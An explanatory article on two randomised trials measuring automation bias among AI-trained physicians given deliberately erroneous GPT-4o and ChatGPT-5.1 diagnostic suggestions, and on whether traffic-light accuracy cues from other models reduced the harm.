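Researchers can ensure there are enough mistakes to study by writing them into the model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions on six invented patients if they wished. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

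One group received correct suggestions for all six patients, while the other received suggestions with serious errors for three of them. Their average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3% respectively, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. But the gap combines the harm from the errors with the loss of correct advice on those three patients. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

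*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians saw suggestions from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

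The traffic light gives the physician a second opinion on whether ChatGPT's answer is right, which the model's own reasoning cannot provide. It does not explain how ChatGPT reached that answer. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models can probably detect an error a researcher inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves.
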